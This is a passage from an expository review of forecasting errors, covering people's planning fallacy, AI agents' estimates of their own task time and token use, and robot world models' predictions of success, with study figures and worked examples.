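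Moore and Healy explain this without assuming any wish to look good. People have imperfect information about how they did, so they guess somewhere between that information and the score they expected beforehand. They know even less about other people, so those guesses stay closer to the expected score. Suppose everyone expects a score of 5 out of 10 before the quiz, and everyone in fact gets the same score:

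| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's actual score | 9 | 1 |
| Estimate of own score | 8 | 2 |
| Estimate of others' scores | 7 | 3 |
| Error about own score | 1 too low | 1 too high |
| Ranking of self against others | 1 too high | 1 too low |

If most people think they are better than average at something, it does not follow that they overestimate how often they will succeed at it. Only errors about one's own performance matter for a self-forecast.

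Researchers have long seen a similar pattern in confidence about general knowledge, where overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and can turn into underconfidence on easy ones. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, call this the hard-easy effect and attribute part of it to how researchers choose their questions. A person might guess that the larger of two cities is the one with a famous football team, a clue that usually works. If a researcher picks many pairs where this clue fails, the person will look overconfident. When Gigerenzer and colleagues drew the cities at random, the overconfidence disappeared.

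The hard-easy effect can also arise in forecasts that are perfectly calibrated. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy tasks, at which it succeeds 80% of the time, and hard tasks, at which it succeeds 20% of the time. If it cannot tell them apart and gives every task a 50% chance of success, its forecasts are right on average, but it is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the hard tasks and underconfident by 30 on the easy ones. These errors come from poor discrimination, and making the agent more pessimistic would worsen its forecasts for the easy tasks. Researchers who tested it only on hard tasks would wrongly conclude that it is generally overconfident.

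## Measured durations of people's and AI agents' own tasks

Researchers can ask both people and AI agents how long a task will take them, then check the forecast with a calendar or a stopwatch. People usually finish later than they forecast, while the newest AI agents usually finish sooner. However, the studies do not all measure time in the same way. The time for a thesis includes every day until the student hands it in, even days when she does no work on it, whereas the time for an agent's run is only the minutes from start to finish.

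### Students who finished late

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named it in 1979. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were nearing the end of an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. On average, the students forecast 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 30% finished by the date they had given.

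The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, a week less than the actual time. That difference could be due to chance, but only 49% finished by their worst-case date, when almost everyone should have. The averages leave out four students who had not submitted two semesters later, so the real delays were longer.

Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and actual times. Asking for the worst case reduced the bias but did not make the forecasts more accurate. The average error was about 23 days for both the ordinary and the worst-case forecasts.

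In two further studies, students named a task they planned to finish soon, such as an essay or a bicycle repair, and predicted when they would finish it. They also stated how certain they were of finishing by then, which gives a probability of success that researchers can score.

| Task | Average certainty | Finished by the forecast time | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School tasks, second study | 74% | 37% | 0.37 |
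| Other tasks, second study | 70% | 43% | 0.27 |
| School tasks, third study | 84% | 44% | 0.40 |

Certainty was also a poor guide to which tasks would finish on time. Its correlation with success was 0.29 for school tasks in the second study, and the third study found no reliable relationship. Students who knew that the researchers would check their forecasts were just as optimistic as those who did not, so a wish to impress the researchers does not explain the optimism.

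People can be badly wrong about when they will finish a task and still be right that they will finish it in time. In the second study, 62 students had a deadline for their school task. On average, they predicted they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, but the work was due in 12.9 days, and 81% of them met the deadline.

### A plan with the delays left out

To find out how students arrived at their forecasts, Buehler and colleagues had them think aloud. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the task and how it would probably go, 7% about past experience, and 3% about problems that might arise. One student, for example, planned to start on Tuesday, get as much done as possible and finish the rest on Wednesday.

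This resembles a single rollout in which nothing goes wrong. Such a rollout makes the forecast too short, even if it shows the most likely course of every step. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of taking one hour and otherwise takes five. Someone who imagines each step going normally will forecast ten hours. The average is 10 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) = 18 hours, and the chance of finishing in ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An agent that ran many rollouts would include the delays in its forecast, provided its world model produced them about as often as they really occur.

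Kahneman and Tversky used the term "inside view" for forecasting from the details of the task at hand. The outside view starts from a base rate, such as how long similar tasks have taken. Reference-class forecasting, a method for planning large projects, is a formal version of the outside view.

Most students could remember being late, but they tended to blame temporary causes. They gave more temporary and more specific reasons for finishing their own projects late than for a friend's delay. A student who blames her last late essay on a broken laptop has little reason to expect the next one to be late.

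In a fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group simply forecast when they would finish, and their forecasts were 1.3 days too early on average. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, which barely helped. A third group also described how they might end up finishing the tutorial at their usual time. Their forecasts and actual times both averaged 7.0 days. But the typical error stayed just under two days, because some students now forecast too late and others still forecast too early.

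On average, these students' imagined plans gave more accurate forecasts than the outside view alone would have. The students remembered usually finishing 1.3 days before a deadline, which implies 5.7 days for those with one week and 12.7 days for those with two. They forecast 3.9 and 7.9 days, and took 4.3 and 9.1.

People who made predictions for someone else did not share this optimism. In the fifth study, each observer predicted when a student from the fourth study would finish. The observers relied more on the student's past record and overestimated the time. Someone who does not know another person's plans may find it harder to imagine them going smoothly.

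### Ignoring the past or misremembering it

In 2005, Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed a different explanation, that people do use their past experience but remember tasks as shorter than they were. A commuter whose trip took 40 minutes but who remembers it as 30 will forecast 30 for the next trip, even without being optimistic about it.

*Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (Roy, 2014) argues that people mispredict how long tasks will take partly because they misremember how long past tasks took. Features of a task such as its length and familiarity bias both memories and forecasts of its duration. People who have done a task more often tend to underestimate its duration more, which suggests that experience contributes to the bias. People who frequently learn how long they took, such as swimmers in training, estimate accurately.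 Roy accepts that wishes sometimes affect forecasts, but argues that much of the bias occurs without them.

The think-aloud results are weaker evidence against this account than they seem. The students rarely mentioned their deadlines either, yet their forecasts correlated with those deadlines at 0.87. People can evidently use information without mentioning it, and that could include memories of past tasks.

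Thomas and König (2018), in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, tested how experience affects people's forecasts of how long a task will take. Forty students worked in a laboratory that had no clock. Half formatted a seven-page essay, making about 200 corrections, and half built a toy castle from 68 pieces. A week later, all of them formatted the essay.

| Average time in minutes | Forecast | Actual |
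|---|---|---|
| Essay, first session | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Castle, first session | 20.5 | 18.8 |
| Essay again, second session | 33.4 | 30.1 |
| Essay after the castle, second session | 19.7 | 38.1 |

Students underestimated the time the essay would take by about half, even though they often did this kind of work. They slightly overestimated the time for the less familiar castle, but the difference could be due to chance. The memory account predicts this pattern, because people who have never built the castle have no shortened memory of building it. Writing the same essay a week earlier removed the bias, although individual forecasts were still often far off (the standard deviation of the errors was 16 minutes).

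The memory account fits less well with a later experiment, in which Thomas and König varied whether students learned their exact time. This made no difference to the bias. All the students in the earlier experiment learned their exact time after the first session, so a corrected memory could explain their improvement, but having recently done the same task seems to have been enough.

Any explanation of the planning fallacy must also allow for the fact that people often overestimate how long short or unfamiliar tasks will take. If they forecast partly from a typical duration, they will guess too high for a two-minute task and too low for a two-hour one, much as people overestimate low quiz scores and underestimate high ones. Thomas and König describe experiments in which people underestimated a task's duration after doing a shorter task and overestimated it after a longer one, as if they had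 started from the earlier duration and not adjusted enough.

Each account may be right about a different kind of forecast. The computer tutorial took an hour of work, but students finished it after about a week, so their forecasts were mostly about when they would do it. Misremembering how long an hour's work takes could not make a forecast wrong by more than a day, but failing to allow for distractions could. In the essay experiment, students worked without a break, so misjudging their working speed is the more natural explanation. People forecasting when they will finish a thesis can make both mistakes.

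### Developers who expected AI to save time

Experienced software developers made a more specific error in a trial by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use the tools on it.

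The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% interval 2% to 39%). They still had a fair idea of which tasks were long. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

Recordings of the developers' screens show that with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They may have failed to imagine these parts of the work beforehand. A developer who pictures the AI producing working code leaves out the time she will spend on suggestions she rejects.

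Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the trial made even larger errors than the developers, forecasting time savings of 39% and 38%. The planning fallacy alone doesn't explain this, because the experts had no attachment to the developers' plans and should have been less optimistic. A shared belief that AI is useful explains both groups' errors more easily.

After the trial, the developers still mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time, and they estimated the saving at 20%. This fits Roy's view that people misjudge past durations, but the question was also unusually hard. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to compare how long a task took with how long they imagined it would have taken otherwise.

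The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some had trouble recording their time because they did other work while an agent ran. The follow-up therefore cannot show whether developers' expectations have become more accurate or whether the tools now save as much time as developers had expected.

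### Agents that expected to take longer

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four language models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a text, and then timed them. Most answers took 1 to 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times too long for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for the older GPT-4o. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, usually underestimated their times, and their forecasts had no reliable relationship with the actual times.

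The models also had to say which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right about random pairs, whose durations often differed by a factor of two or more. Garikaparthi also chose 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was actually quicker. GPT-5 got only two right, as if it had judged duration by apparent difficulty.

A model that guessed at random would do this badly about 3% of the time. Garikaparthi tested four models, so the chance that at least one would do this badly by luck is about 13%. The other three scored close to half. Some pairs of tasks also differed very little in duration, such as one pair that took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

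Newer agents do better on longer tasks. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on 222 tasks, including programming, web research and office work. Each agent forecast how many minutes each task would take, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
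| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Average ratio of forecast to actual time | 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical error in either direction | 3.8-fold | 2.9-fold | 2.6-fold |

The averages are geometric means, so a forecast twice as long as the actual time and one half as long cancel out. The forecasts rose roughly in line with the actual times. When a task took ten times as long, Sol and Fable's forecasts were about eight times as long, and Astra's were about thirteen times as long. But even Fable's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6, so its small average error is a poor guide to its error on any one task.

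Each agent did each task only once in this test, so part of the error comes from variation between runs that no forecast could have predicted. Knowing how long a task needs is also different from keeping to a schedule. When the researchers told Astra how long to work, its running time typically differed from the requested time by a factor of only 1.18.

### Borrowed human durations

Garikaparthi argues that AI agents overestimate their own time because language models are trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people but cannot observe their own speed. That speed depends on the hardware and on how busy the service is, neither of which appears in the text the model receives. A model trained on text that says a program takes ten minutes to write may forecast ten minutes even if it can write the program in ten seconds.

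Models seem to lack an internal clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken. Given the record of the run, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When they removed timestamps and other clues from the record, the factor rose to 5.4. An agent predicting a task's duration beforehand has even less information, because there is no record of the run yet.

The low guesses of the two open models are consistent with the explanation, because a borrowed duration that is too long for a fast model can be too short for a slow one. OLMo3-7B took about 27 seconds to answer, while GPT-4o took 8.

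However, models do not simply report human times as their own. An earlier experiment with Sol and Fable 5 changed only whose time the question asked about. Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding one large program, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. On short tasks, the kind Garikaparthi used, the models' estimates for themselves were no shorter than those for people. Borrowing human times is therefore most plausible for answers that take seconds.

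For longer tasks, the models may instead rely on a similar rough estimate of how long such work takes an agent. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, although they ran for different lengths of time. In an earlier test on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its code, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus looked well calibrated because it happened to run for 85 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes and looked far too pessimistic. Fable 5.1's smaller bias may likewise be partly due to its being the slowest of the three.

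### Too much time, too few tokens

Agents make the opposite error when they forecast effort. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working in four settings, including box-pushing puzzles, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own unfinished run, one step at a time, and asked how much more it would need to finish. The models had to give a range or declare the task impossible. They estimated in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, except in the warehouse, where they estimated money, weeks and storage space.

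In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it. Most of the estimated ranges did not include the true figure. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

An agent can underestimate its tokens and overestimate its time because the second forecast also depends on speed:

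time = tokens ÷ tokens per second

An agent can underestimate how much work a task needs and still overestimate how long it will take. Suppose it expects to need 24,000 tokens and assumes that it writes 20 per second. It will forecast 20 minutes. If it actually needs 48,000 tokens but writes 80 per second, about the speed that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Fable 5.1, it will finish in 10 minutes. Time spent waiting for tools complicates the calculation, but the same two errors can still occur together.

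The human error and the agents' error may then have the same source. An agent that imagines its plan without wrong turns will expect to use too few tokens, just as the students expected to need too few days. It will also tend to overestimate its chance of success, because a wrong turn can cause failure as well as delay. People know their own working speed better than agents do, so leaving out delays makes their time forecasts too short. In an agent's time forecast, a larger error about speed can hide this effect. This remains a conjecture, since neither study collected forecasts of both time and tokens from the same agents on the same tasks.

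An agent can also stop early because it wrongly believes it has finished, which makes its time forecast look too long. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average but stopped after 17.5, and it rated its work about 20 percentage points above its score on the hidden tests. Opus 4.8 overrated its work by about as much, although its time forecasts were nearly right on average. The later Opus 5 usually underrated its work.

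Stopping early probably accounts for only part of the gap. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, the longest time requested was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same for nearly two-thirds of the tasks. So on most tasks, working longer would not have improved the result.

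## Robot success rates imagined in a world model and measured in reality

Robots allow a stricter test of simulated forecasts than people do, because an engineer can run the same policy hundreds of times in a world model and then on a real machine. Engineers would like the two success rates to agree because real trials are slow, and someone has to watch each attempt and put the objects back afterwards. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation of 2,500 trials that took 100 hours of human work. Most of these studies aim to compare policies, but a robot that runs its own policy in the model can use the same procedure to forecast its own success.

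### Running a policy on imagined images

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built a world model by further training Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, on robot recordings until it could predict how a scene would look after a given sequence of arm poses. Their robot had two arms and four cameras. Each imagined attempt started from the four real camera images and a written instruction, such as putting a brown bar in the top pocket of a lunch bag. The policy then reacted to generated images from all four cameras. A person watched the resulting eight-second video and judged whether the robot had completed the task.

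The researchers compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks. The imagined success rates ranked the versions accurately and rose with the real rates, but were lower than them. In total, the study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots to check the world model's predictions.

They also tested unfamiliar scenes by editing the first image and rebuilding the edited scene on a real table. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the model correctly predicted that an extra toy on the table would matter least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. Imagined and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the four kinds of change, though four data points are very few. The videos also showed how the policy failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the imagined robot reached for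 a more familiar banana.

In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) also let policies react to generated images, but they compared the results with those from LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator for robot arms. They ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states in LIBERO and in their world model. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The world model's success rates put all eight policies in the same order as LIBERO's and differed from them by 2.8 percentage points on average and by at most 7.

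Davies and colleagues then trained a policy entirely inside PrimeSim, where it could have learned to exploit the model's errors. Its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while PrimeSim's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, so the training had not inflated the estimate. The training was deliberately short, however, and with longer training the policy might still have learned to exploit errors.

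In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated six policies that had each made 90 attempts on real robots. Their world model, HF-WM, generated a video of each attempt from its first image and the actions the real robot had carried out. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the video showed a success. The imagined and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 across the six policies and differed by 2.4 percentage points on average.

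| | Veo | PrimeSim | HF-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Starting points per policy | 80 | 300 | 90 |
| Source of the actions | Policy reacting to imagined images | Policy reacting to imagined images | Recording of the real attempt |
| Judge of success | People | Image classifier | GPT-5 |
| Reference | Real robots | Physics simulator | Real robots |
| Error in success rates | Too low | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |

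### Success rates and single attempts

A world model can predict every policy's success rate without predicting which attempts will succeed. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time, and the world model shows success on a random 60% of its attempts. Over many attempts the two rates will match, and if the same holds for every policy, the correlation across policies will approach 1. But the imagined and real outcomes will agree on only about 52% of the policy's attempts (0.6² + 0.4²), and the AUROC for those attempts will be about 0.5.

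PrimeSim's small error is compatible with this. If each policy made two independent sets of 300 attempts in LIBERO, the two success rates would differ by chance by about 3 percentage points on average. PrimeSim's average error of 2.8 points is about as small as that of a second run in LIBERO, so PrimeSim is very useful for comparing policies. But we can't tell from this error how many individual attempts it predicted correctly. Two independent sets of 90 attempts would typically differ by about 5 points. HF-WM's average error was only 2.4 points, which is a weak sign that it also predicted many individual attempts correctly.

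In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted individual predictions of success or failure. In a simulator, four policies made 240 attempts at three two-armed tasks, such as handing a block from one gripper to the other. Two world models, the older Ctrl-World and the new DreamTrue, generated videos from the recorded actions. People who did not know which model had made a video judged whether it showed a success.

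| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across 24 groups of ten attempts | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Imagined minus actual success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Attempts predicted correctly | 84% | 90% |

DreamTrue mispredicted about one attempt in ten, but its estimate of the overall success rate was almost exactly right because its 12 errors in one direction nearly cancelled its 11 in the other. Always predicting failure would have been right for 60% of the attempts, and both models did much better. Part of their advantage may come from separating strong policies from weak ones and easy tasks from hard ones, which past success rates could also do.

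Ma and colleagues score each video of an imagined attempt from 0 to 3, and a video with the right outcome always scores higher than one with the wrong outcome. A distorted video that ends correctly gets 2 points, while a realistic one that ends wrongly gets 1. Scoring image quality alone would often reverse that order.

### What recorded actions give away

HF-WM and DreamTrue had an advantage in these tests because recorded actions include the policy's reactions to real events. If a cup slips from the gripper, the recording shows the arm going back for it, and a model or a judge could infer the slip from that movement. A self-forecast made before a task has no such recording, so it has to let the policy react to imagined images.

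Running the policy inside a world model adds new sources of error. If the model wrongly shows the cup in the gripper, the policy will move on to the shelf instead of trying the grasp again, and the rest of the rollout will differ from the real attempt. The policy may also choose worse actions because it learned from real camera images and the generated ones look slightly different, and these errors can compound.

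Recorded actions are suitable for the narrower question of whether a fixed sequence of movements would work. When a policy reacts as it goes, even a perfect world model may not predict the outcome of every attempt, because a slightly different grip can change the result. At best, it can give the right probability of success. Davies and colleagues removed one source of variation by having each policy always choose its preferred action.

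### Actions that should fail

A model that shows success too readily may still look accurate when it simulates good policies, because most of their attempts succeed. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, therefore tested world models on actions designed to fail. They took successful robot recordings and altered the actions in six ways, such as gripping too weakly, letting go too early or overshooting the object. The starting image stayed the same. They define a model's optimism bias as the share of failing actions for which it shows a success:

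optimism bias = P(the model shows success | the action really fails)

A model with an optimism bias of 0 shows every failure as a failure, and a model with a bias of 1 always shows success. Yang and colleagues tested 12 configurations of world models, six that received motor commands and six that received written descriptions of the action. A vision-language model judged each video's outcome by a majority vote over seven images from late in the video.

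The optimism bias ranged from 13% to 87%, and nine of the 12 configurations showed success for more than half of the failing actions. Models given motor commands scored between 51% and 87%, while those given text scored between 13% and 69%. Text may make the task easier, since a description of a gripper that lets go too early nearly states the result. Wan 2.1 had the lowest score, 13%, but it also completed only 58% of ordinary tasks. A model that often fails to show successes will tend to have a low optimism bias, even if it is bad at recognising failures.

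Optimism bias can change with a model's size and training, as it did in the DreamDojo models. The researchers compared versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, before and after further training on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot succeeding at tasks.

| DreamDojo version | Ordinary tasks completed | Failing actions shown as successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 14% | 51% |
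| 2 billion, further training | 92% | 77% |
| 14 billion parameters | 18% | 87% |
| 14 billion, further training | 92% | 87% |

Further training made both models much better at ordinary tasks, but it made the smaller one more likely to predict success for actions that fail and left this bias unchanged in the larger one. Nearly all the bias scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. With so few cases, differences of 10 or 15 points between models could be due to chance, but the smaller model's 26-point increase probably is not.

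MiraBench assumes that the altered actions fail, since nobody carried them out to check. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, applied the same kinds of alteration at various strengths and ran every altered sequence in the simulator. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered attempts still succeeded. Some predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic may therefore be correct, particularly where the alteration was mild.

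Xu and colleagues then tested a released model, Cosmos Policy, on attempts whose outcomes they had verified. Cosmos Policy chooses actions, predicts future images and estimates a value that reflects the chance of success. If a value above 0.5 counts as a forecast of success, the model predicted success for 79% of the 484 failures and about 70% of the successes. Its AUROC was 0.497, about the same as chance, so its values did not help distinguish successes from failures.

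On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the same method instead gave low values to almost all attempts. Only 2.5% of failures and 0.3% of successes got a value above 0.5, and the AUROC was 0.48. This is probably because the model learned to give lower values when success was more steps away, so values are low for most of a long task. The model had almost no optimism bias on these tasks, but it was no better at recognising failures.

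### Why world models learn to expect success

Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because engineers collect them to teach policies what to do and often discard the failures. Yang and colleagues suggest that a world model trained on such recordings bases its predictions more on the starting scene than on the action. It can therefore predict success even when the action shows clear signs of failure.

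Suppose a world model is trained on recordings of a robot, and 98% of those that start with a cup on a table end with the robot lifting it. The odds of success are then 49 to 1. If the gripper closes in a way that is ten times as common in failures as in successes, the odds fall to 4.9 to 1, so the model should still predict success with a probability of 83%. This would be correct for the skilled people who made the recordings. But if the actions come from a policy that succeeds only half the time, the same evidence should reduce the probability of success to 9%. The base rate the model learned from the recordings does not apply to the robot using it, much as people who misremember how long past tasks took can misjudge how long the next one will take.

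A model may even learn to ignore the action. Xu and colleagues prove that if the training data contain only one action for each scene, a model that ignores the action can fit the outcomes as well as one that uses it. For example, if every recording of a certain cup shows the same successful grasp, the picture of the cup is enough to predict the result. The proof shows only that this shortcut is possible, and a network may still learn about actions by comparing similar scenes.

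Tu and colleagues found signs of the same problem in six other world models. They estimated the robot's actions from the generated videos and compared them with the actions the models had received. For all six models, the match was worse in failed attempts than in successful ones. But the successes and failures came from different sets of recordings, so unfamiliar scenes may explain part of the difference.

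### Training on altered actions

Simply adding failures to the training data can make a model more pessimistic about everything. Xu and colleagues designed CureWM to teach the model which actions fail. The method takes a successful demonstration and changes the actions from a certain moment on, for example while the robot is carrying an object. A simulator or a real robot then runs the altered sequence and records the outcome. The model trains on the original data and the altered attempts, including those that still succeeded, so it can compare different actions that start from the same scene.

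| LIBERO-Goal | Extra training on original data | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failures valued as successes | 80% | 30% |
| Successes valued as failures | 31% | 38% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |

CureWM greatly improved the model's ability to separate successes from failures, though it also produced more false alarms. The 30% comes from the best of four training runs, which averaged 38%. The AUROC also rose from 0.54 to 0.71 when the researchers compared only attempts with the same kind and strength of alteration, so the model did more than learn to recognise the six kinds of alteration. But only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations absent from the original training data.

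The benefit carried over only partly to other tasks. The AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.63 and from 0.47 to 0.59 on two sets of tasks for which the model's training data included no altered actions, but it stayed at about 0.49 on LIBERO-10's long tasks.

Altered demonstrations also worked better as training data than ordinary failures. The researchers trained two models on the same successes, adding 140 failures by the robot's own policy to the first and 140 failures from altered demonstrations to the second. The average value of successful actions was only 0.014 higher than that of failing ones in the first model but 0.124 higher in the second. This may be because an altered attempt matches the successful one up to the moment of the change, but the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

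In another comparison, the researchers labelled every altered attempt as a failure, including those that had succeeded. The average value of successful actions fell to 0.15, compared with 0.58 under CureWM. This model gave failures lower values because it gave lower values to nearly everything.

CureWM also helped on a real robot arm that picked up a cup. The researchers counted a predicted video as a success if it was closer to a recording of a success than to one of a failure. A model that received further training only on successes predicted success for 27 of 30 failing action sequences, and CureWM for 10. This measure probably overstates how often the models predict success. In one set of 15 failures, 13 videos from the model before either kind of further training counted as successes, but a majority of human raters saw success in only 8. For CureWM, 6 videos counted as successes, and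 the raters saw success in none.

Li and colleagues changed the final positions of recorded arm movements and had DreamTrue generate several videos of each result. They did not execute the altered movements, so they had no real outcomes to compare with the videos. Some errors are visible without that comparison, such as an object that stays in the air after losing its support. The researchers trained a vision-language model on human judgments of such defects and used its scores to reward DreamTrue for plausible videos. In 160 test cases, human raters found faulty interactions in 48% of the videos before DreamTrue was trained with these rewards and in 6% afterwards.

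This avoids having to carry out thousands of failures, but a plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. For example, a video with no visible defect might show the gripper missing a cup and leaving it standing, when the real gripper would have caught the cup's edge. The comparison with Ctrl-World doesn't show how much this training improved forecasts of success either, because the two models also differ in their design and original training.

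Tu and colleagues trained HF-WM in a similar way. To test what the altered actions contributed, they compared it with a version given the same kind of training on unaltered actions. Training on altered actions reduced the mismatch between commanded and visible actions by about 10% in failed attempts and left it unchanged in successful ones. They also had to reward HF-WM for following the commanded actions. When they rewarded only physical plausibility, it tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved, since a motionless scene breaks no laws of physics.

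### Why Veo's forecasts were too low

Most of these models are too optimistic about failing actions, yet Veo underestimated how often policies succeed. The two findings are compatible, because a success rate also depends on how the model treats attempts that really succeed. Let s be the policy's real success rate, o the model's optimism bias, and m the share of real successes that the model shows as failures. Then:

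imagined success rate = s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × o

Suppose a world model turns 40% of real failures into imagined successes (o = 0.4) and 30% of real successes into imagined failures (m = 0.3). A policy that really succeeds 80% of the time will have an imagined success rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%, which is 16 percentage points too low. A policy that really succeeds 20% of the time will have an imagined rate of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46%, which is 26 points too high. If o and m are the same for every policy, the imagined rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, even though nearly all of them are wrong.

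Two other results fit this pattern. A second world model tested by Davies and colleagues underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points, and its errors grew as the policies got better. In the test by Li and colleagues, Ctrl-World overrated policies most where they rarely succeeded. The pattern resembles the hard-easy effect in people.

Veo may have missed many real successes because its images were flawed. Choromanski and colleagues report that it had trouble with small objects and close contact. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Such a flaw is more likely to turn a success into a failure than the reverse, because every stage must go right for an attempt to succeed. The policies run in Veo also had to react to the flawed images, whereas MiraBench and CureWM used fixed actions, so their results do not include mistakes caused by a policy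 reacting to a faulty image.

A robot therefore can't correct the forecast of its own success by always lowering it. If Veo's pattern holds for other models, a capable robot should raise its forecast, while a robot with a poor policy may need to lower it. Engineers have to test the robot in reality to find out which applies.

### Robots that report their own confidence

In a 2022 online experiment, Nicholas Conlon, Daniel Szafir and Nisar Ahmed studied how people use a robot's forecast of its own performance. Participants guided a simulated robot through a grid world and could switch between steering it themselves and letting it steer. When the robot reported its confidence before the task, people's reliance on it matched its ability more closely, and they performed better. Such a report helps only if it is accurate. If a robot reports 90% confidence but succeeds 40% of the time, people will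 leave it in control too often.

A robot arm has to rely on a learned world model, unlike the simulated delivery robot that Conlon and colleagues later built, and it needs time to produce a forecast. PrimeSim generates about ten time steps per second on a single processor, and each step represents a tenth of a second, so a simulated attempt takes about as long as a real one. A hundred simulated attempts at a 30-second task would take about 50 minutes, unless the robot could use many processors at once.

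Estimating value is much quicker because the robot does not have to imagine the whole attempt. Xu and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy's value estimates on 225 recorded attempts to open or close drawers and doors in a simulated kitchen. Three-quarters of the way through each attempt, the released model's estimates separated eventual successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.63. After training on altered actions that included drawers and doors, the AUROC was 0.84. A robot could use a low estimate as a warning to stop or ask for help. But many failures are already visible at that stage, so the result does not show that the robot could have predicted them before it started.

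Better forecasts also did not make the robot better at its tasks. The version with an AUROC of 0.84 opened the drawer in 25 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 for the released model. Another version, trained only on altered grasping actions, opened it in 17. Cosmos Policy uses the same network to choose actions and estimate their value, so training it on failures can disturb its choice of actions. When the researchers stopped it from learning to imitate the failed actions, it opened the drawer in 20 attempts, but its forecasts did not improve.

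A robot can also use its forecasts to choose between actions. Tu and colleagues had a policy propose four short sequences of movements at each decision. HF-WM generated a video of each, a separate model scored the videos, and the robot carried out the best-scoring sequence. This raised the success rate across 90 simulated tasks from 27.8% to 30.0%, a gain of two tasks. Xu and colleagues found no clear benefit from a similar method. The four proposals come from the same policy and often differ only slightly, so choosing between them requires more precise forecasts than telling a strong policy from a weak one.

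## Language models' forecasts of their own success on tasks

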